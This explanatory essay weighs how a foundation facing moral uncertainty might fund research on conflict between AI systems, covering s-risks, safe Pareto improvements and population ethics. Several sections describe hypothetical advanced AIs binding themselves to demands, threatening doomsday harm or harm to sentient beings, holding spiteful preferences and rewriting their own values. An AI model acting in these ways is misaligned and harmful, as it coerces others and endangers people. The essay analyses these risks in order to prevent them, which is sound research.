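# Dividing philanthropic money under moral uncertainty: what share should go to research on conflict between AI systems?

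## The decision and the field it concerns

A philanthropist facing moral uncertainty has to divide a budget among causes without knowing which moral view is right. This is hardest when a cause ranks first under one view and much lower under the others, as research on conflict between AI systems does. Researchers in this small field study how powerful AI systems might threaten each other, fail to strike bargains or fight, and how people could prevent this. Its strongest supporters hold that preventing extreme suffering matters much more than bringing good lives into existence, a view most people do not share.

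An invented foundation has $100 million to give away, and its trustees find three moral views plausible. On the present-generation view, the people who matter are mainly those alive now or soon, and the money should go to work such as malaria prevention. On the upside-focused view, the main goal is a large, flourishing long-term future, and the money should go to preventing human extinction and keeping AI under control. On the suffering-focused view, preventing severe suffering matters much more than creating good lives, and research on conflict between AI systems is the top priority. The trustees have the least confidence in the suffering-focused view but are not prepared to dismiss it. Depending on how they take that view into account, AI conflict research should get nothing, a few million dollars or a third of the budget.

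### Uncertainty about facts and about values

Most uncertainty in giving concerns facts. The standard approach is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total, which economists call expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the rule with a physician, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, death −100 and partial relief 90, then B and C each average 0 and A scores 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best drug. A divided budget is similar because, on each moral view taken alone, some other way of spending the money would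 be better.

Moral uncertainty is doubt about basic moral principles. Two trustees might agree on every fact about AI and still disagree on whether sparing one person a life of torment matters more than bringing a thousand happy people into existence. The same entry gives an example of why this doubt seems to matter for action. Suppose someone thinks there is a 49% chance that animals of a certain species have moral standing, and can do something that would benefit one human very slightly while harming those animals massively. It seems reckless to go ahead merely because the view that permits the act is slightly more probable.

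Some philosophers, known as externalists, deny that moral doubt should affect choices. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on her beliefs about morality. Harman argues that otherwise ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing, which she thinks it does not. Weatherson objects that a person who tries to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, cares about rightness as such and not about the people her act affects. The usual reply is that people have to choose even though nobody can easily find out what the true principles are. Externalism may be a correct account of which grants would be right, but it gives the trustees no way to choose among grants while they are unsure.

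Uncertainty in philanthropy is usually about worldviews, which are broader than moral theories. A worldview is a set of debatable moral, factual and methodological assumptions that favours one kind of giving. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, regularly uses the term. According to its *Worldview Diversification*, four worldviews currently guide its grants: one centred on measurable gains in health and wellbeing, one on preventing global catastrophes, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that extends moral concern to animals. They differ on values, on what counts as evidence and on how soon results should appear. None of the four is suffering-focused in the sense used here, though Coefficient Giving does not present the list as exhaustive.

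Coefficient Giving concedes that a funder that knew which worldview was right should put all its money there, just as an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock. It also grants that philanthropists can take more risk than investors because they face no equivalent of bankruptcy. Its main reason for dividing the money is that worldviews may have no common scale for comparison, so no neutral calculation could pick the best one. It calls this position controversial. Its other reason holds even if worldviews can be compared. Each worldview has a limited stock of excellent opportunities, so a funder that gives everything to one ends up paying for mediocre projects there while good ones elsewhere go unfunded. This reason matters more for large funders. Coefficient Giving thinks a small donor can sensibly stay within one cause, but a foundation with $100 million could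 quickly exhaust the best openings in a small field.

### What AI conflict research studies

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British research charity, published its current plan for this work in April 2026. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* starts from the possibility that advanced AI systems will be able to make credible commitments, meaning that they can bind themselves to a course of action in a way others can check. A human negotiator who swears never to back down can still back down. An AI might instead hand the negotiation to a subagent that must follow instructions the other side can inspect, or change its own values so that it no longer wants to back down.

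The ability to make commitments could greatly help AI systems cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two parties gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. An AI could commit to cooperating if and only if the other side has made the same commitment, which would remove the temptation to cheat.

The same ability can also lead to disaster for both sides. In the agenda's main example, two AIs dispute a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's lock-in only after a delay. During that delay, each has a reason to move first, since a rival that sees a fixed demand for 60% can only settle for 40% or fight. Both therefore lock in 60% and find out too late that their demands add up to 120%. If a fight would destroy much of the resource, almost any division would have been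 better for both, but neither successor can accept less than 60%.

An obvious fix is to make the commitment conditional, demanding 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni argues that this may fail because an AI that expects its rival to notice the escape clause and exploit it by demanding more does better to leave the clause out. Both sides can reason this way, so both may return to the unconditional demand. Greater intelligence does not obviously help, because the problem comes from what each side expects the other to do with the information.

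Threats, which are commitments to cause harm unless another party gives something up, are a worse problem. In another example from the agenda, two AIs negotiate over which values to instil in a more powerful successor. The first intends to demand a 50% share no matter what. The second intends to demand 80% and to trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. The demands total 130%, so they can't both be met and the device goes off. The second AI uses the damage as a bargaining tool, whereas in the 60% case the damage is a by-product of fighting over something. Nobody would have been harmed if the first AI had given in, which is why threats attract a party that expects the other side to yield.

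Most of the research is about when capable agents would fall into such traps and what they or their developers could do beforehand. CLR's preferred remedy is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. In the doomsday case, the two AIs might keep the same demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will fight without the device. CLR also tests whether current models endorse rash commitments, and it is preparing to hand some of the conceptual work to AI assistants.

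All of this reasoning assumes a form of AI that does not yet exist. DiGiovanni acknowledges that it is unclear how well evidence from present models will carry over to later ones. He also thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs would probably adopt SPIs without anyone's help. The case for funding the work today therefore depends on how likely early systems, or the people in charge of them, are to close off that option by mistake, and on how much harm would result.

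### Why suffering-focused views put it first

An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed so far. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by origin: they would arise as side effects of large projects with other aims, from natural processes, or from intelligent beings who cause harm on purpose. Conflict between AI systems matters most for the deliberate kind. A threat works only if it targets something the other side cares about, so an AI that cares about the welfare of people, or of other minds able to suffer, gives a hostile rival a reason to threaten that welfare. If the threat fails and the rival keeps its commitment, it carries the threat out. A rival with the resources of a whole civilisation could cause unprecedented suffering this way.

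Such an outcome requires a chain of unlikely steps: rival systems of comparable power, binding commitments, a threat against sentient beings, a refusal, and no one able to stop the threat from being carried out. The case for the field is that even a small chance of something so large can make up most of the total. The following figures are invented to show only the arithmetic, and they leave out present-day happiness.

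| Possible future | Chance | What it contains | Share of the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world goes on much as now | 89.9% | 1 unit of suffering | 0.9 units of suffering |
| Vast flourishing | 10% | 1,000,000 units of happiness | 100,000 units of happiness |
| Extreme suffering after AI conflict | 0.1% | 1,000,000 units of suffering | 1,000 units of suffering |

The rarest future accounts for about 99.9% of the expected suffering. Halving its probability and shifting the difference to the ordinary future would remove 500 units of expected suffering, whereas ending all suffering in the ordinary future would remove less than one. A suffering-focused funder who accepts these figures has little reason to fund work on any other future.

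An upside-focused funder can accept the same figures and still rank the field very differently. Raising the chance of flourishing from 10% to 11% adds 10,000 units of happiness. If a unit of happiness counts as much as a unit of suffering, that is twenty times better than halving the risk of extreme suffering. Halving the risk is better only for someone who weighs suffering more than twenty times as heavily as happiness, or who sees little value in adding happy lives to the world.

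The choice also depends on how likely the third future is, which nobody has measured. If the chance were one in a hundred million, its expected suffering would be 0.01 units, and even the suffering-focused funder would do better to work on the suffering that exists today. Many people also distrust any argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome overrides everything else, which philosophers call fanaticism. The obvious way to avoid it is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. The strongest case for AI conflict research therefore requires both an unusual weighting of suffering and some tolerance for reasoning about remote possibilities.

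The ethics of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) fit this account. On its *About us* page, CLR describes its primary ethical focus as reducing involuntary suffering in humans, animals and possible artificial minds, and adds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. It combines this focus with pluralism about values and a strong emphasis on cooperating with people who hold other views.

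The other two views also give some reason to pay for the work, since a war between AIs could kill everyone alive at the time and end any prospect of a flourishing future. Trustees who lean towards these views must decide whether a dollar spent on preventing AI conflict does more than a dollar spent on better-known dangers. The listings at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, are a rough guide to opinion among people who take such risks seriously. S-risks appear there under "Emerging priorities", while loss of control, engineered pandemics and global health are among the "Core problems". Conflict between AI systems is even less prominent in official assessments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and has no separate heading for AI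 conflict.

### Who works on it and who pays

CLR grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation and became an independent charity at the end of 2021. It is small and makes grants as well as doing research, and only part of its work is research on conflict. Its other research stream studies how harmful personalities arise in language models. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), six of that summer's eight research fellows were working on this other stream and one on SPIs, and "very limited capacity" was holding back the SPI agenda. At the end of 2025, CLR asked donors for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. That is 0.4% of the money available to the invented foundation.

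Coefficient Giving is the best-known of CLR's institutional donors and by far the largest funder introduced here. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it gave up the name Open Philanthropy on 18 November 2025, it reported that it had helped Good Ventures give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had also directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 alone. It compares causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little money they already attract, and how far more money would advance them. AI conflict research does well on the second criterion because it attracts little money. How many individuals it affects, and how deeply, depends on the moral view, and there is little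 evidence either way on how far more money would advance it.

CLR's other named institutional donors are Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. Individuals give to it as well.

### The order of the decision

The trustees must first choose which worldviews to consider and give each a credence, the probability or weight they put on its being right. Leaving a view out gives it a credence of zero, so this step can decide the outcome before anyone estimates what a grant would achieve. They then work out what a further grant to AI conflict research would achieve by each view's standards, since the same project can be good value on one view and nearly worthless on another.

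Next they need to check whether that value is positive or negative. Research on threats might teach someone to make more effective threats, and work that changes how one AI bargains might leave it more open to exploitation. If the likely effect is harmful on some view, a larger grant makes things worse on that view, and no rule for dividing money can correct the mistake.

Once this is done, the trustees need a rule for turning credences and values into dollars. They might put every view on one scale and maximise the total, divide the money among the worldviews and spend each portion by that worldview's standards, or simulate bargaining between representatives of the views. These rules can produce very different grants from the same inputs. The trustees then have to compare the resulting share with what other funders already give, because the field may be unable to use the whole sum well.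 Finally, they vary the credences, the estimates and the rule to see how much the grant changes. If a modest change in one doubtful number raises the grant from nothing to $30 million, they know to examine that number before approving the grant.

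## Choosing which worldviews count and how much weight each gets

Coefficient Giving has used two different lists of worldviews, and comparing them shows how much judgment goes into drawing one up. In 2018, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it had three worldviews. Under the long-termist worldview, a grant's value was how far it improved the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. Under the near-termist, human-centric worldview, it was how much the grant improved people's lives over the next few decades. The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview used the same horizon but gave most fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of the moral weight of a human. The list came from two yes-or-no questions, whether the far future should dominate and whether animals count. These give four combinations, but Open Philanthropy merged the two long-termist ones because they would lead to nearly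 the same grants.

The current list has four entries. Global health and wellbeing has roughly replaced the human-centric view, the animal-inclusive view remains, and preventing global catastrophes covers much of the long-termist view. The fourth entry, scientific and technological progress, is new. Open Philanthropy also funded science in 2018, but treated this as a separate allocation with practical benefits, such as recognising promising research early and building relationships with other donors.

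Neither list separates suffering-focused from upside-focused views. In 2018 this followed from how the long-termist worldview was defined, which assumed that bringing a happy person into existence has considerable value. Open Philanthropy recognised that someone could reject this assumption, still care most about the far future, and work only on preventing a vast future full of suffering. It thought this was a much narrower target than reducing the risk of human extinction. The current worldview on catastrophes covers both extraordinary harm and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so extinction and extreme suffering now fall under one heading. A grantmaker working under that heading who values happiness as highly as suffering could easily rank AI conflict research low every year, and nobody in the organisation would have the job of objecting.

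A narrow target is a poor reason for leaving a view off the list. It affects what a grant can achieve, which the trustees have to estimate later for every view. At this stage they only need to ask whether they could imagine accepting the view after hearing the best case for it, and whether accepting it would lead them to fund anything the other views would not. The suffering-focused view meets both conditions.

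By the same test, the trustees' list of three views is short. In autumn 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited (23%) completed an online survey of their philosophical views. On normative ethics, 30.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. The figures were 32.1% for deontology, which centres on duties, and 37.0% for virtue ethics, which centres on character. (Respondents could choose more than one.) All three of the trustees' views compare grants by their outcomes. A trustee who thinks the foundation owes something special to the workers who made its fortune will not find that view on the list. The foundation can defend a short list as a way to keep the work manageable, provided it remembers that the omitted views have received a weight of zero.

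### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set the weights is to use the funder's own credence in each worldview. Coefficient Giving gives more money to the worldviews it finds more credible overall, and says it has no precise formula for this. In 2018 it considered asking interested staff to fill in their own numbers, discussing the differences and taking the median, with the donors making the final decision.

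Suppose the invented foundation has five trustees, and each privately writes down a credence in the suffering-focused view. The answers are 0%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 30%, so the average is 10% and the median is 5%. On a budget of $100 million, choosing one over the other could shift $5 million. Without the trustee who wrote 30%, the average would also be 5%. The trustees settle on the average because they don't want to ignore the colleague who has thought about the matter most. They give the present-generation view 50%, the upside-focused view 40% and the suffering-focused view 10%.

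It is not obvious what the 10% means, but it could be a forecast of where the trustees would end up after long reflection. Open Philanthropy's leadership reasoned this way in 2018, when it estimated an over 10% chance that it would eventually value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more highly than a simple count of lives saved today implies. A forecast at least gives people something definite to disagree about, but nobody can check it because nobody reaches the end of reflection.

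A small group of trustees can check its judgment against other people's opinions, but it has to decide whose opinions to count. One reason Open Philanthropy gave in 2018 for putting more weight on long-termism was that the people who seemed most knowledgeable about effective altruism disproportionately favoured it. Those people may well be right, but many of them probably became knowledgeable because they already found the ideas attractive. Similarly, staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) would presumably give suffering-focused views much more weight than malaria researchers would. Polling the general public avoids this selection, but it means asking people who may never have thought about the question.

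Finally, trustees can read the arguments and judge how strong they are. This is the only one of the three sources that addresses whether a view is true. But there is no agreed way to turn a good argument into a percentage, and trustees judge the arguments using the same intuitions that produced their credences.

### How common suffering-focused views are

The survey of philosophers doesn't help here. None of its 100 questions covered population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing, or how to weigh suffering against happiness.

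*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on the public's views. It reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in all, mostly recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks in the United States. (Althaus worked at CLR.) In one experiment, some participants imagined a world where part of the population always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if someone were torturing them. Others imagined lives that mixed the two. Both groups gave the percentage of happy people, or happy time, at which it would be better for the world to exist than not. Each group's average answer was about 75%, a ratio of about three to one.

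Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so someone who weighs equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally could still ask for 75%. The researchers therefore told another 278 participants that both experiences were mild and equally strong, so that a person who had an hour of each would call the combination neutral. The average answer for populations fell to about 62%, or 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. Most people in the sample seem to give suffering some extra weight, but the 37% who answered 50% or 51% gave it almost none.

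Caviola and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked about creating people. Participants judged that adding one very happy person to a world would make it better by as much as adding one very unhappy person would make it worse. A second experiment repeated the question with an empty world and with a world of ten billion people. These judgments count against the idea that ordinary people see no value in creating happy lives.

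At larger scales the asymmetry came back. Participants compared two civilisations lasting millions of years, one ten times as large as the other, and rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the smaller) to 7 (strongly for the larger), with 4 as indifference. For happy civilisations, the average rating fell from 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people to 3.71 when it was between one billion and ten billion, so on average, participants no longer preferred the larger population. For unhappy civilisations, it fell from 3.04 to 2.32, so the preference for the smaller population grew stronger. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that promotes suffering-focused ethics, takes this result as a sign that the public would, on average, rather prevent terrible futures than create enormous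 happy ones. That is a fair reading of the averages up to ten billion people, but the study did not ask about trillions, and some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments even though the researchers had told them to assume it away.

None of these experiments counted how many people hold a suffering-focused view. An average of 62% could come from mild concern spread evenly, or from a majority near 50% and a minority near 90%. The nearest thing to a headcount is a study by the economist Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe. He asked about a couple deciding whether to have a child, and 15% of respondents thought that a life full of suffering would be relevant to the decision while a life full of happiness would not. Nearly 75% thought both relevant. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites three other results, which point to stronger views:

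- In a 2017 poll of 14,866 people by the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, about a third ranked "minimizing suffering" highest among the aims of a future civilisation.
- In a survey of 99 people, about 45% said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering.
- In a pilot study by Caviola's team, 172 people required on average about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

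How much these ratios matter depends on the stakes. With the invented figures used earlier, someone who values happy lives would put preventing AI conflict first only if they weighed suffering more than twenty times as heavily as happiness. Ratios of 1.6 and 3 are well below that threshold, and a ratio of 100 is well above it. Because the wording of the question seems to move people across the threshold, the surveys support only the loose conclusion that mild priority for suffering is common, and that probably only a minority, whose size nobody has measured well, give it enough priority to put AI conflict research first. This is compatible with the trustees' 10%, but also with 5% or 20%.

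### The case for giving suffering priority

One argument starts from the view that we have a duty to make people happy but no duty to create happy people. A couple who decide against having a child who would have had a good life deprive no one, but if they knowingly have a child whose life will be nothing but agony, they wrong that child. An essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) applies the same reasoning to whole worlds. Its writer used to be a classical utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, and so had to regard the absence of sentient life as tragic. He came to reject that conclusion. On this view, a lifeless planet is no misfortune, a planet full of torment is a terrible one, and preventing such torment matters much more than filling a lifeless planet with happy people.

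Another argument is that some suffering is too bad for other people's happiness to make up for. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a strong version of this from premises that many people would accept, though he does not himself claim that we should accept the result. He relies on two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
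2. However many good lives join a population, the overall change is for the worse if enough lives not worth living join as well, even ones only just below the line.

The argument also relies on three background assumptions. They are that any two populations can be ranked, that if population A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking.

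Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of barely bad lives. Then, by addition, *m* tortured lives would be no worse than *m* × *k* barely bad lives. That contradicts premise 1, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. By premise 2, for any number of wonderful lives, there is some number *n* of barely bad lives that would make adding them all a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than those *n* lives, so adding the wonderful lives together with one tortured life is also worse than adding nobody.

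A milder position leads to similar practical conclusions. It holds that each extra happy life adds slightly less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. Suffering and happiness can then matter about equally in a small population, but suffering can matter much more in a very large one. The Center for Reducing Suffering finds versions of this idea in the philosopher Hurka's work, and notes that Parfit, who founded modern population ethics, took it seriously before rejecting it because of its implications.

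### Objections and replies

The best-known attack on these views is the philosopher Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. Negative utilitarians judge acts by their consequences and give suffering more weight than happiness, or count only suffering. Ord distinguishes four forms of negative utilitarianism and objects to each.

If only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether a joyful utopia without any suffering declines into a world whose only pleasures are mild ones, piped music and potatoes. If happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering, we would be obliged to cause this decline to spare one inhabitant a pinprick. A more careful version says that happiness can outweigh suffering up to some threshold, but not beyond it. Ord replies with a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. Somewhere in the series,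 a tiny difference would have to be infinitely important, unless the sudden break is in the number of pinpricks or the value of happiness instead.

That leaves the weak form, on which suffering counts for more. Ord asks what "more" means, since happiness and suffering have no shared natural unit. If the unit is moral importance, one unit of each matters equally by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If the unit is how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing, the view faces what he considers the main problem for all four forms. People willingly accept some suffering for greater happiness, as when they train for a race. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. Someone who gives happiness a tenth of the weight of suffering must stop them, although this would leave everyone worse off.

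This is a serious objection to anyone who discounts happiness inside a single life, as participants in the equal-intensity experiment did when they wanted a person to be happy about 60% of the time before the life counted as good overall. It is a much weaker objection to Mogensen's conclusion, which compares whole lifetimes. His argument allows that a runner whose training pays off has a better life, but it rules out compensating one person's torment with other people's joy. The view that creating happy people matters little similarly avoids the objection, because it can let people who already exist make whatever trade-offs they like.

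The threshold version still faces the problem of the sudden break, and the first premise of Mogensen's argument includes such a break. He also doubts a popular piece of evidence for the view, Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Readers who sympathise with the citizens who leave may be reacting to the wrong done to the child. When he imagines the same child suffering in a distant country, where the city's happiness neither causes nor depends on her misery, he no longer feels that the happiness fails to outweigh it.

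Many philosophers reject negative utilitarianism because it seems to favour human extinction, which would end all human suffering. Mogensen offers two replies on behalf of the threshold view. First, the threshold might lie at suffering so extreme that we cannot be confident anyone will ever reach it. Second, a ranking of populations does not alone settle what people should do, since they may have other reasons to preserve humanity. Even such an extreme threshold might cover the torments that worry s-risk researchers. Classical utilitarians also have a problem with extinction, because they would have to approve of killing everyone if a larger and happier population could replace them. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that Gustafsson, who wrote a paper against negative utilitarianism, concedes that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts for classical utilitarianism.

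Ord also says that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) criticizes the essay for making strong claims without directing readers to published work that challenges them. Even if Ord is right about how little support negative utilitarianism has, a trustee should not assume the same of suffering-focused views in general, since most of them make weaker claims than the theory he attacks.

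Mogensen's conclusion depends on five principles. A trustee who gives each an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, has to give the conclusion at least 33%. At 60% each, the minimum drops to 8%. But someone who finds the conclusion absurd will take that as a reason to doubt one of the principles, and Mogensen himself considers giving up the second, on the grounds that some lives might be good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones. The arguments are strong enough to make a credence of zero look careless, but they don't show that 10% is better than 5%.

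### When is one view really two?

If each worldview gets equal weight, the number of worldviews on the list determines how much each receives. The table shows what the suffering-focused share of the $100 million would be if the money were divided in proportion to the weights.

| How the trustees draw up the list | Equal weights | Credence weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three views | $33.3 million | $10 million |
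| Present-generation view split into a human and an animal version | $25 million | $10 million |
| Upside-focused view also split in two | $20 million | $10 million |
| Only the suffering-focused view split, into a strict and a moderate version | $50 million | $10 million |

Nobody's moral opinions change from one row to the next. With credences, splitting the present-generation view divides its 50% between two versions, perhaps 35% and 15%, and leaves the other views' weights unchanged. This is a strong reason to prefer even rough credences to equal shares, which look neutral but let whoever writes the list of views determine the result.

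A view's credence secures it a share of the money only if the view is listed separately. If the trustees followed the lists from 2018 or today, they might combine the upside-focused and suffering-focused views into one long-term worldview with a credence of 50%. A programme officer who shares the majority opinion could then spend all $50 million on preventing extinction and controlling AI. The 10% credence in the suffering-focused view would still count towards the 50%, but it would not affect any grant.

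Open Philanthropy's reason for merging its two long-termist views suggests a sensible rule of merging views that would fund the same things and separating those that would not. This can group people with different values. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes between how much good a person thinks it takes to outweigh a given amount of bad and the ratio of bad to good she expects in the future. A trustee who weighs happiness and suffering equally but expects the future to be mostly miserable will want many of the same grants as one who gives suffering a hundred times the weight. The two could share an entry as long as they agree about the grants. If new evidence made the first trustee more hopeful, her credence would move to another entry.

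### Dropping a view with a small credence

Trustees cannot research every view that has some chance of being right, so they may want to exclude views below a minimum probability. A cut-off also guards against fanaticism, where a view with almost no support outweighs all the others because its supposed stakes are enormous. But any threshold, such as 1% or 5%, is arbitrary, and a view just below it would get no weight because of a tiny difference in somebody's guess.

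A cut-off also brings back the problem of splitting, even for funders who use credences. With a 5% cut-off, the trustees' suffering-focused view is kept if it is listed as one view at 10%. If it is split into the four forms that Ord distinguishes, at 2.5% each, all four are excluded, although their supporters might well agree on AI conflict research. The trustees should therefore group views by the grants they favour before applying any cut-off.

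Small credences can also matter because the field is tiny. CLR's appeal at the end of 2025 was for $400,000, so even a credence of 0.4% would cover it if the foundation divided its money in proportion to its credences. At 0.1% the sum would be $100,000, and the foundation could spend much of that on staff time deciding how to use it. That cost is a better reason for dropping a view than the claim that a small credence can be treated as zero.

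## Estimating what conflict research is worth under each worldview

The trustees have kept the suffering-focused view on their list, so they need to estimate what another $1 million of AI conflict research would achieve by the standards of each view. Nobody has measured the effect of such research, and the conflicts it aims to prevent may never happen. But the trustees can break the estimate into smaller questions and answer them one at a time.

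### A chain of four factors

The research does good only if several things are true together. More than one powerful AI system has to exist at the same time, and the systems have to deal with one another. They have to be on course for serious conflict. Research done now has to make that conflict less likely, and the conflict has to be bad. The value of a grant is the product of the four:

*value of $1 million = chance that several powerful systems interact × chance of serious conflict if they do × share of that risk the research removes × badness of the conflict*

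The first three factors are factual, so one set of numbers should serve for every worldview. A trustee who cares mainly about people alive today and one who cares most about extreme suffering have no moral reason to disagree about how many powerful AI systems there will be. The fourth factor is partly factual too, since it includes how many people a conflict would kill and whether it would create suffering on a vast scale. The worldviews should differ only on how much each of these outcomes matters. If the trustees first estimate the factual parts together, someone who dislikes suffering-focused ethics will find it harder to express that dislike by calling conflict improbable.

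The closest published work to this chain is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better.) They list conditions that must hold before the research can help, but they attach no probabilities to them. They also assume without argument that the expected losses from conflict are large enough to be worth thinking about. The trustees will have to supply the numbers themselves.

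The first factor depends on how AI development goes. A system so far ahead that nobody can oppose it has no rival on Earth to fight. If several companies or governments reach a similar level at about the same time, their systems will have to settle disputes with one another. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources as bargaining, from algorithmic trading and litigation to diplomacy between national AGI projects. AI systems are certain to bargain in this sense, so the uncertainty is whether the systems that bargain will be able to cause a catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk also includes wars between different civilisations, so some risk would remain even if a single system took control of ours.

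### Would capable AIs avoid conflict unaided?

The most important objection to funding the field concerns the second factor. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. An AI capable of waging a catastrophic war should also be able to find that settlement.

Knowing why rational parties fight helps in judging how strong the objection is. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on the political scientist Fearon's 1995 account of war and gives three main causes. The first is private information. A country that does not know how hard its neighbour will resist may gamble on a quick surrender and end up in a long war. The second is the inability to make binding promises. A country whose rival is about to become much stronger may attack now, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.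 The third is miscoordination, as with the two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60%.

AIs might be much better than governments at sharing private information and making binding commitments. An AI could let a copy of its rival inspect a copy of itself, and the copies would report back only what the two sides need to strike a bargain, so neither would give away its military secrets. The two could also make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Dafoe calls the general idea the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis.

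Miscoordination is harder, because each side has to choose its demands while unsure what the other will demand. But a formal result favours optimism even here. As Macé and colleagues explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, DiGiovanni and two co-authors showed in 2024 that agents who are transparent enough to each other have strategies that are plausibly in each one's own interest and that, if all adopt them, leave no agent worse off than if it had accepted the deal it likes least. In the 60% case, giving in completely would leave an AI with 40%, so neither would end up with less than that, however badly the talks went. If capable AIs will reason their way to something like this, the chance of disastrous conflict is close to zero, and so is the value of research to prevent it.

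The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) accepts much of this, since it expects advanced AIs to adopt safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default. But it argues that disaster is still possible, and it gives several kinds of reasons.

The first is timing. AIs may be able to start destructive wars some time before they can redesign themselves, read each other's inner workings or foresee the conflicts their own reasoning will lead to. Clifton argues that in that period they may be little better than humans at making peace. Competition could prolong it, since an AI that stops to make itself transparent may fall behind its rivals. Clifton adds that some limits might never go away. For example, if others can only learn how willing a civilisation is to fight by running resource-intensive simulations of it, disclosure would be difficult even for a civilisation that wanted to be open.

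The 2024 result also rests on three assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that agents commit independently of each other, that they do not expect a rival who refuses an SPI to bargain harder against those who accept one, and that they can verify how the other side's commitment would have responded to commitments nobody made. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the core argument may hold without the first assumption, but he lists all three as open questions.

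People might also rule out an SPI by accident. With one kind of SPI, a surrogate goal, an AI comes to care about something harmless slightly more than about what its owners really value, so a rival who wants to threaten it does better to threaten the harmless thing. Suppose that, as a precaution, developers who have never heard of surrogate goals forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, and its rivals would go on threatening what it really cared about. DiGiovanni thinks the developers could easily have avoided this by writing in an exception.

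Finally, some AIs might not mind conflict. The argument from intelligence doesn't apply to an agent that enjoys its rival's losses, or would rather punish forever than accept less than its preferred terms. Clifton considers the pure forms of such preferences quite unlikely, but milder versions also matter, because they shrink the range of settlements an agent prefers to fighting. Training could produce such preferences. If developers keep whichever AI scores best relative to its opponents, an AI can do well by lowering its opponents' scores, much as evolution sometimes favours spite.

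Most of this reasoning comes from CLR, but Goldstein, a philosopher outside it, reaches a related conclusion in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He applies the same theory of war to conflict between AI and humans, and argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. His argument gives only limited support to the reasoning about conflict between AIs, since two AIs might understand one another far better than humans can understand either. But it is a reason to doubt that early AIs will be transparent to everyone from the start.

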